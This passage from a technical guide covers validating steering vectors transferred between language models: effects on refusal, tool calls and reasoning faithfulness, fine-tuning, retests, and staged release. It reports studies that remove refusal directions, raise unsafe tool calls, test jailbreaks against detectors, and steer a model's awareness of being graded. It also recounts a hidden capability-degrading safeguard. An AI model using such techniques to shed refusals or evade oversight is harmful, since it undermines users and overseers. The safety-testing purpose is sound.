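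Most of the change came from the prompt's format. When Pinto added the parts of the agent setting one at a time in Qwen2.5-7B, the instructions for writing thoughts and actions accounted for the whole increase, and the working tool added almost nothing. Steering only before the first tool result produced 88% of the full effect, and steering only after it produced none. Less detailed tests in Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B also suggested that the format was responsible. An engineer could therefore catch much of the problem by testing the vector with the agent's real prompt, even before the tools work.

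Nobody yet knows how to predict the ratio. Pinto preregistered a prediction based on how much the agent format alone changes refusal, but the results from Yi-1.5-9B contradicted it. The evidence that the effect can shrink for refusal suppression also comes mainly from Yi. Three other models gave no usable ratio because Pinto could not find enough strengths at which the effect was neither too small nor already at its limit.

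### Testing tool calls as well as text

An agent can refuse a request in words and carry it out through a tool in the same response. A test that checks only the text for refusals would count this as safe. In their October 2026 study of transferred vectors, Bonás and colleagues therefore scored the tool calls themselves. In one scenario, a user asks the model to exclude job applicants who attended public schools or live in poor neighbourhoods. Ministral-3-14B refused without steering, but when steered with a vector transferred from the 8B model, it proposed a tool call that applied the filter.

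To build the vectors, the researchers measured how often each model made unsafe calls in 35 scenarios and gave activations more weight when such calls were more frequent. They used other scenarios to choose the layer and steering strength, then tested the vectors on 40 more, in five languages with four responses each. Positive steering was meant to increase unsafe calls when the system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests, and negative steering was meant to reduce them when it did not. The table shows changes in percentage points.

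| Source → target | Increase, transferred vector | Increase, native vector | Reduction, transferred vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B → 27B | 76.0 | 0.9 | Not tested |
| Ministral-3-8B → 14B | 3.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → 70B | 27.5 | 76.8 | 35.2 |

These figures don't show which kind of vector is better, because the researchers chose each vector's strength separately. In Llama-3.1-70B, they used a strength of 8 for the native vector and 4 for the transferred one. The native result in Qwen3.5-27B is also doubtful, because they chose the vector's layer using scenarios with only four unsafe responses, all from closely related requests.

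Random vectors changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in the target models. But in Llama-3.1-70B, a vector built from shuffled labels raised it by 46.5 points, more than the transferred vector did. So although the transferred vector clearly affected tool use in that model, its effect is poor evidence that it worked through a concept of unsafe calls.

The measured effect also depended on the judge. In a check on Llama-3.1-70B, two language models disagreed on 59% of the 952 cases they judged, and the measured reduction in unsafe calls ranged from 12.4 to 38.6 points. A team that changes judges between two tests may mistake a difference in the judges' standards for a change in the vector.

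All these calls were proposals. Bonás and colleagues also ran 400 tasks in simulated environments where the tools worked, using vectors built for the smaller models themselves. Positive steering raised the share of runs with an unsafe action from 28.5% to 67.5% in Qwen3.5-9B and from 33.3% to 51.3% in Ministral-3-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, positive steering had increased unsafe proposals but did not significantly increase unsafe actions. They did not test the transferred vectors in these environments, so the effect of those vectors on completed actions is still unknown.

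The planned use also includes the language of the prompts. A vector built from prompts in one language usually worked in the others, but sometimes much less well. In Llama-3.1-8B, negative steering reduced unsafe calls by an average of 44 points in the vector's own language and 20 points in other languages. In Hindi, vectors from other languages reduced unsafe calls by only 5 points, compared with 40 for the Hindi vector.

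### When the place of use matters more than the training examples

Building the vector from examples that more closely resemble the planned use does not always help prevent such failures. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built vectors to make a model's written reasoning reflect more accurately what had influenced its answer. They built the vectors in one setting and tested them in others. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it, and measured how often the reasoning mentioned the cue.

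In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised this rate by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but by only 10 on a set of reasoning puzzles (BBH) and 6 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). In Gemma-3 4B, it had almost no effect on any of these sets. Vectors built from one set of questions had about as much effect on a second set as vectors built from the second set itself. The same was true across four kinds of cue. Four ways of building the vector gave similar gains on MMLU, from 24 to 28 points.

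On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors built from MMLU or BBH questions had no positive effect on those sets but worked on GPQA. Testing a vector only on the set used to build it may therefore lead an engineer to discard a useful vector or deploy one that fails. Testing it in the planned setting is more informative than improving the training examples.

The researchers also checked whether the vector had made the models rely on the cue more. For Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, the share of answers that matched the cue hardly changed (32% to 35%), while the share of those answers whose reasoning didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. But in several other cases, Nguyen and colleagues found that steering made many answers start mentioning the cue and almost as many stop mentioning it. With 129 to 165 test questions per setting, a gain of 6 points is a net change of only about nine answers.

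### What fine-tuning does to a steered model

Teams often fine-tune a model after deploying it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied what this does to steering that an engineer has built into the weights. To remove a direction $d$ of length 1, the engineer replaces every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W' = W - d\,d^\top W$$

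The outputs of the edited matrices have no component along $d$, so the model needs no extra step when it runs. The edit is possible because removing that component is a linear operation on the matrices' outputs. Adding a constant vector is not linear, so the engineer can't build an ordinary steering vector into these matrices in the same way.

Glass and colleagues edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters so that they stopped refusing harmful requests. They then trained each edited model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, a reward model scored the edited model's own answers. About 0.1% of the example answers were refusals, and the reward model gave harmful answers low scores, though neither kind of training was meant to undo the edit. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

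| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

The edit lowered refusal in Llama-3.1-8B by 95 points, and 45 points of that drop (47%) remained after supervised fine-tuning. On average, the edits kept 31% of their effect after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the difference doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer.

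The researchers also strengthened a direction for brief answers, which the training data did little to counteract. This edit cut the average answer from 108 tokens to 61. The average was 69 after supervised fine-tuning and 59 after reinforcement learning. But even for this direction, supervised fine-tuning returned SOLAR-10.7B's answers almost exactly to their original length.

Fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit to the weights in any of the 20 runs, so inspecting the weights would have shown the edit almost intact even in models that had gone back to refusing. The amount of the direction restored in the weights did not correlate significantly with how far refusal returned. Glass and colleagues suspect that the models learned to refuse by routes that do not use the edited direction, but they did not identify those routes. They recommend validating each model's behaviour again after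 fine-tuning.

This study did not test vectors added at run time. Fine-tuning can't alter such a vector, but it can change how the model responds to it. If the updated model produces refusals through a different mechanism, a run-time vector along the old direction may have lost its effect too. An engineer can at least recompute a native vector from the updated model, which is why Glass and colleagues prefer run-time steering where it is available. For a transferred vector, the equivalent is to refit the map, because the old map predicts activations that the target no longer produces. An old vector may still partly work, since vectors swapped between versions of one model in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* usually kept part of their benefit.

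### A reasoning model from the same family

Training a model to reason at length can change its response to steering more drastically. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, ICML workshop, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The test questions invite common errors of judgment, such as ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test.

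Steering along a probe direction smoothly changed the rate of these errors in the ordinary Llama model. On the three most affected kinds of question, the rate fell from 69% at a strength of −5 to 31% at +5, with no incoherent answers. In the reasoning model, the same procedure changed the error rate only slightly and with no consistent trend at any of the four layers tested, although a probe could still detect the distinction in the model's activations.

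The reasoning model still made many errors on some of these questions, so a lack of errors to correct is not the whole explanation. But Liu and Sreedhar used the same fixed scale of strength for both models, and the suitable strength can differ greatly even between closely related models. They do not rule out that a recalibrated vector, or one that changes as the reasoning proceeds, would work. A shared architecture is therefore not enough reason for an engineer to reuse the old strength or test results.

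### Changes that call for a retest

| Change | Why an earlier pass may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt or output format | The same push can have a much larger or smaller effect | Effect and strength, with the new prompt |
| New tools | The model may refuse in words but still make the call | Tests that score calls and completed actions |
| New language or type of request | The vector may do less, or push the wrong way | Effects for that language or type separately |
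| Fine-tuning | The old behaviour can return even if the steering is intact | All behavioural tests, after refitting the map |
| Replacement by a successor or reasoning version | The new model may respond differently | Everything, as for a new target |
| Compression of the weights | The model's unsteered behaviour can change | Effect and side effects |
| New layer, strength or method of steering | The earlier test covered a different intervention | All behavioural tests |

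Teams can easily overlook compression because they often treat it as routine. When Bonás and colleagues stored model weights in 4 bits instead of 16, two of their three smaller models gave more unsafe responses in the scenarios used to build the vectors, and the third gave fewer. Glass and colleagues warn that compression might undo steering built into the weights, though they did not test this.

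Each retest should include a new run without steering. For example, a model steered to refuse less might refuse 10% of requests before fine-tuning and 20% after. The vector may have weakened, or the model may now refuse more often even without it. Only a new unsteered run can show which explanation is right. Reusing the old prompts and judge makes the results easier to compare, but some new prompts are needed if the use has changed.

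The engineer does not need to retest the transferred vector when the source model is updated. The vector is a fixed list of numbers, so changes to the source model cannot affect it unless the engineer transfers a new one.

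## Deciding whether to deploy: a sequence of tests with a worked example

An engineer deciding whether to deploy a transferred vector can save work by running the easiest tests first and stopping at the first clear failure. The tests range from checking the map, which requires no generated text, to a staged release, which requires thousands of real conversations. The order also matters because some tests determine settings that others depend on. For example, measurements of side effects at one strength are of little use if the engineer later changes the strength.

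### The tests in order

| Test | Question | Data | Stop if | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the map | Do the fitting texts vary along the vector? | Source activations on those texts | The score is below 0.8 | Measured, but only for refusal |
| Layer and strength sweep | Does any setting change the behaviour and keep the text coherent? | 20 to 50 prompts kept for tuning | No setting does | Judgement |
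| Effect | How far does the behaviour move from the unsteered rate? | About 200 new prompts | The gain is too small to be useful | Judgement |
| Controls | Do other vectors of the same size work as well? | The same prompts and at least 19 mapped random vectors | A control reaches half the gain | Syed's rule, a convention |
| Side effects | What else changes? | Ordinary prompts, capability questions, jailbreak attempts | A serious failure occurs, or capability falls by more than 2 points | Judgement for failures; Ding and colleagues' convention for capability |
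| Planned use | Does the vector still work with the real system prompt, tools and languages? | Realistic tasks | The gain disappears or new failures appear | Judgement |
| Staged release | Are there rare failures that the tests missed? | Live traffic and an unsteered comparison group | A warning level set in advance is reached | Judgement |

Only the coverage threshold comes from a measured relationship. In the refusal experiments of Armstrong and colleagues, runs with a coverage score below 0.8 recovered 4% of the native effect on average. Syed chose half of the real effect as the limit for controls, and Sadeghi and Becker describe their 80% and 50% recovery cut-offs as "round values rather than estimates". An engineer can still use these numbers, but should fix them before seeing any results and make them stricter where a failure would do more harm.

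For the sweep, Bosco and Srinivasan try several strengths on a small set of prompts and keep the largest one that leaves the text coherent. They detect incoherent text by looking for repeated word sequences. The other tests need a coherence check too, because a judge can count broken text as a success. When Armstrong and colleagues removed Gemma-2-27B's own refusal direction, every answer became repetitive, but a classifier for unsafe text still flagged 91% of them as unsafe, which on its own would suggest that the removal worked very well.

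The engineer should run every test that follows the sweep at the strength planned for deployment. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, and an ordinary difference-of-means vector may well behave more simply. But his results show that half the strength need not give half the effect, and that two vectors that passed their tests separately may not be safe to use together.

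The side-effect tests should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with steering, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's writing. The tests should also include jailbreak attempts, even if the vector has nothing to do with safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues) found that difference-of-means vectors consistently changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, especially simple template-based attacks.

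Published results are a poor substitute for testing the planned use. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian note in *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) that researchers have mostly studied steering vectors on multiple-choice questions and toy tasks. They instead tested vectors that steer the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. An engineer who plans to steer summaries should test the vector on summaries too.

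### A worked case

In this invented example, a company wants its customer-service assistant to admit when the help pages do not contain an answer. An engineer transfers an "I don't know" vector from an older model and finds a coverage score of 0.93, which is not reassuring but is not low enough to stop. The engineer tries 15 combinations of layer and strength on 20 tuning prompts, picks one, and tests it on 200 new questions that the help pages do not answer.

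| Condition | Answers that admit not knowing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Native vector | 120 of 200 | 60% |
| Transferred vector | 96 of 200 | 48% |
| Mapped random vector | 50 of 200 | 25% |

The transferred vector gains 28 percentage points and the native vector 40, so recovery is 28/40, or 70%. The random vector gains 5 points, which is 18% of the transferred vector's gain and well below Syed's limit of half.

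These figures are less certain than they look. A share $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is 3.5 points for the transferred vector. Recovery combines the errors of three such shares. If they are independent, its standard error is about 11 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 91%. Sadeghi and Becker's two cut-offs both lie inside it, so 200 prompts are too few to call recovery strong or weak. Running the same prompts in all conditions would usually narrow the interval somewhat, but halving it takes about four times as many prompts.

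The random vector's extra 5 points could be chance, since the standard error of that difference is 4.2 points. But a single random vector is weak evidence, so the engineer draws 18 more and runs each on 50 of the prompts. If all 19 had a true rate of 25%, noise alone would push the highest result to about 36%. The transferred vector's rate should therefore be clearly higher than the random vectors' rates if its direction matters.

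Next, the engineer runs 300 ordinary customer questions with the transferred vector and finds no serious failure, such as an invented refund policy. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three. Syed used it to conclude that a classifier with no errors on 60 answers had an error rate of at most about 5%. For 300 prompts the bound is 1%, which allows 100 serious failures a day if the assistant handles 10,000 conversations daily. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts without a failure. These bounds assume that the judge detects every failure. If it misses half of them, the 1% bound rises to about 2%.

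The engineer also measures accuracy on 1,000 general questions, and it falls from 70% to 68%. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so the fall is within sampling error. Comparing the answers question by question can give a clearer result. If steering made 30 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers correct, the standard error is 0.6 points and the loss is almost certainly real. If those counts were 120 and 100, the standard error is 1.5 points and the fall could still be chance.

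Together, these tests require about 4,300 generated answers. Nearly half are for the 1,000 general questions, which the engineer runs with and without steering. Software can judge nearly all the answers, but people should check a sample. In Bosco and Srinivasan's study, two people labelled 300 answers without knowing which condition produced them and agreed on 89%. The automated judge matched 94.8% of the labels they agreed on.

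The transferred vector has passed so far, but the native vector did better by 12 points, with a standard error of about 5. Since the engineer has already built the native vector, it is the better choice unless it causes more side effects. The transferred vector would match the native one at 1.43 times its current strength if its effect is proportional to strength, but the disturbance to unrelated text would double, since it grows roughly with the square of strength.

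### How common the target cases are

A vector that helps on selected test questions can still be useless in ordinary traffic. Suppose the help pages lack an answer to 100 of every 1,000 real questions. The transferred vector then produces 28 more honest admissions per 1,000 questions, but it also acts on the other 900. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, native "unknown" vectors made models decline 1% to 7% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. If the assistant normally answers all 900 correctly and the vector makes it decline 3% of them, the company loses 27 good answers, nearly as many as the admissions gained.

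The 200 test questions also need to include some that the model confidently gets wrong. Sadeghi and Becker sampled several answers to each question and called an error confident if the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Steering towards "unknown" raised the share of declined questions by 18 to 44 percentage points for uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points for confident ones. A test set made up mostly of uncertain errors would make the vector look much more useful than it is.

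### Steering only flagged prompts

To limit the damage, a deployer can run a detector on each prompt and switch the vector on only when the detector flags that prompt. The model then behaves as before on every other prompt.

Bosco and Srinivasan tested this with Falcon-Mamba-7B, using its own refusal vector as a defence against jailbreaks. Steering on every prompt reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 98% to 5%. But it also made the model refuse 86% of harmless prompts that were worded to sound harmful, compared with 12% without steering. With a detector, the attack's success rate was still 5%, and the refusal rate on those harmless prompts stayed at 12%.

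The detector had been trained on the same type of harmless prompt, so this was an easy test. On a harder set of harmless prompts, the detector fired on 21% and the steered model refused 46.3%. Returning a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fired worked as well against the attacks as steering did, and the refusal rate on the harder set was similar, at 47.5%. For refusal, then, the vector added nothing beyond what the detector and a fixed message could do. A fixed message may also be enough for an assistant that only needs to say "I don't know". Steering flagged prompts makes more sense when a fixed message isn't enough, such as when an assistant should answer upset customers more gently.

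A detector can also fail in ways that a test of the vector would miss. When Bosco and Srinivasan trained detectors only on plain prompts, the detectors in both transformers flagged every harmless prompt wrapped in a jailbreak template. Adding wrapped harmless prompts to the training data fixed this in both. Optimising an attack against the whole system raised the attack success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%, because the attacker could try to get past the detector.

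In the worked case, suppose a detector flags 80 of the 100 unanswerable questions and 45 of the 900 answerable ones. Applying the vector only to flagged questions would then add about 22 honest admissions instead of 28, but lose only one or two good answers instead of 27. The real loss would probably be larger, because the flagged answerable questions are likely to be those where the model's confidence is lowest.

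Sadeghi and Becker tested a method very close to this. They steered only the questions that a probe flagged. The method had to keep at least 80% of the extra "I don't know" answers on uncertain errors and at least halve the number of correct answers lost. The probe protected correct answers, but the method met both requirements only on Qwen. An engineer should therefore test the detector and the vector together, at the planned detection threshold.

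### Comparing the alternatives

Before deploying any vector, the engineer should try a prompt on the same 200 questions. A weak first prompt is not enough reason to turn to steering, because the results depend on the wording. In the SteerScope tests by Yang and colleagues, a fixed template with the concept filled in raised the 2B model's concept score by 0.77 points and lowered relevance by 0.30, while an instruction that a language model had written for each concept raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11.

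Fine-tuning can have a larger effect but needs more data. Yang and colleagues tested LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and found that it raised the concept score by 1.08 but lowered relevance by 0.30 and fluency by 0.03. They also combined the three scores into one and measured how much of the English improvement remained in other languages. LoRA kept 92%, prompting kept all of it, and the difference of means kept only 46%. However, the difference of means retains much of its effect when built from only a few examples.

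If prompting fails and the engineer has enough labelled examples, a native vector is usually the next thing to try. It needs no map, so it avoids transfer errors. The engineer may not even need labels. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons inside open-weight models as steering vectors. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. The paper selected neurons based on which texts activate them and how they affect the output. These vectors steered about as well as trained methods.

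The engineer can also use the transferred direction only as a detector, without changing the model's activations. Directions transfer better for detecting a concept than for steering it, and a detector cannot damage the model's answers because it does not change them. In the worked case, it could send flagged questions to a human agent. This option suits a team that has a good transferred probe but a disappointing steering vector. The team should not assume that the probe would also steer well. In *Ghost Hunt*, a probe direction built from six questions did no better than random directions at switching off backdoors.

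### Too few labels to learn a vector, but enough to test one

The best practical reason to transfer a steering vector is that testing one can take fewer labelled examples than learning one, because a test involves estimating only a few rates rather than thousands of vector entries.

Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the two class averages, $V$ the total variance within each class and $m$ the number of labelled examples per class. The estimated difference of means contains noise with an average squared length of $2V/m$. If this noise is spread over many directions, it is nearly at right angles to $\delta$, and the cosine between the estimated and true vectors is about

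$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{2V}{m\|\delta\|^2}}}$$

Sadeghi and Becker measured a variance of about 0.01 per entry in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds up to about 41 over 4,096 entries. If the class averages were 2 units apart (an invented figure), the cosine would be about 0.70 with 20 examples per class and about 0.91 with 100.

An engineer with 20 unanswerable and 20 answerable questions could use them all to compute that rather noisy native vector, leaving none for testing, or use them to test a transferred vector. A true gain of 28 points, as in the worked case, would be about two standard errors on the 20 unanswerable questions. The answerable questions would show whether the vector makes the assistant decline everything. This test is too small to measure recovery precisely or rule out rare failures, but it could detect a vector that does nothing or breaks the model.

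Bosco and Srinivasan found a benefit of this kind for detection. They compared two directions, each built with the same number of labelled prompts from the target, between 4 and 64. One was transferred from a source with plenty of labels, using a map fitted to the target prompts. The other was a native difference of means. They tested both on a category of harm that was missing from the labelled prompts. The transferred direction ranked prompts better however many labelled prompts were used. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for the native direction. On familiar types of harm, both were nearly perfect and the advantage disappeared.

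It is unclear whether this benefit extends to steering. It probably does not for refusal, since a native vector built from 16 prompts of each kind recovered 97% of the full effect. A concept that is harder to separate is a better candidate, provided the engineer has enough examples to test the result.

### Releasing the vector in stages

Once a vector has passed the offline tests, the system can generate steered answers to a sample of real questions while showing users only the unsteered ones. This lets the team see how the vector behaves on real traffic without exposing users to it. The team can then switch it on for a small random share of conversations and compare them with unsteered conversations from the same period.

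The team should expand the deployment by steering a larger share of conversations while keeping the vector's strength fixed. Hewitt's results show that a vector can do something different at each strength, so every increase, even from a low starting strength, would be a new intervention that needs its own tests.

A small trial can find common problems quickly. If users complain about 2% of 1,000 unsteered conversations and 4% of 1,000 steered ones, the difference is more than two and a half standard errors. Rare failures take much longer to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the team needs about 30,000 steered conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day with the vector on for 1% of them, collecting that many would take 300 days, so the team has to widen the release before it can rule out such failures.

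Setting a run-time vector's strength to zero switches it off but doesn't fully reset a conversation in progress. Serving software usually stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and these results still contain the vector's effect. The conversation also still includes any answers written under steering. The off switch should therefore clear the stored results and, after a serious failure, start a new conversation.

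Recording the vector, layer, strength and model version with every answer also helps, because otherwise the team can't tell whether a complaint concerns a steered answer. The team should agree in advance who can switch the vector off and at what level of complaints or failures. A false alarm does little harm, because the assistant returns to its unsteered behaviour.

### A documented case from Anthropic

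In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it might use steering vectors in a deployed model. Willison (2026) quotes the original safety documentation for Claude Fable 5, which described a safeguard against using the model to develop competing frontier models. On such requests, Anthropic would make the model less effective through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors or small-scale fine-tuning. Users would not see when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

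AI researchers objected to the secrecy, and Anthropic apologised and changed the policy the day after the release. Flagged requests now go visibly to the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The new policy doesn't need a steering vector.

Little is public about how well the original safeguard worked. The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) briefly describes it as a run-time modification of the model's capabilities. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. Anthropic then monitored distress through the model's behaviour and internal probes, and found no increase in the version it launched. The card does not specify which of the possible methods that version used. It also gives no figures for how much the safeguard reduced performance or how often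 it affected the wrong requests, so other engineers can learn little from it about testing a steering vector.

Anthropic also used steering in its own evaluations, to study the model rather than serve users. Steering against the model's awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks, which shows that a vector aimed at one internal state can change other behaviour.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that the secret safeguard plausibly broke a commitment in Claude's constitution that the model should help as well as it can or make clear where it does not. It also argues that companies should take guarantees about changes made while a model runs as seriously as their specifications for its behaviour. Secrecy also weakens the monitoring that a staged release depends on, because users who don't know that a model is steered are less likely to recognise and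 report a fault in the steering.

### When skipping validation might be reasonable

The case for skipping validation is strongest when the stakes are low, the two models are from the same family and the map has high coverage. For example, someone might transfer a vector for a cheerful tone from a small model to a larger one, for a chatbot that only they use.

The refusal results give this case some support. Among Armstrong and colleagues' runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95, 94% recovered at least 80% of the native effect. If the same were true of the cheerful vector, the chance of a weak result would be about 6%. Suppose full validation takes five hours and a weak vector would waste ten. Skipping validation would then waste 0.6 hours on average, so it is the better choice. Validation would save time on average only if a weak vector wasted more than about 83 hours.

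But the 6% is for refusal, and nobody has measured the corresponding figure for tone. It also counts only weak effects as failures. A vector can recover all of the native effect and still make the chatbot worse at arithmetic, so the chance that something goes wrong is higher than 6%.

The fact that two models belong to the same family is less reassuring than it seems. Once the map covered refusal, average recovery was the same within families as across them, and steering that worked in the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B had little effect on the reasoning version.

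The owner of the chatbot has to read some steered answers anyway to choose a strength, and reading 20 is a useful test. If the vector spoils 15% of answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 20 will be bad. For a private chatbot, this quick check may be all the validation worth doing. The owner can skip the random controls, the 1,000 capability questions and the staged release, because they will see any failure and can switch the vector off. They can no longer rely on this once other people use the chatbot or it can act through tools.
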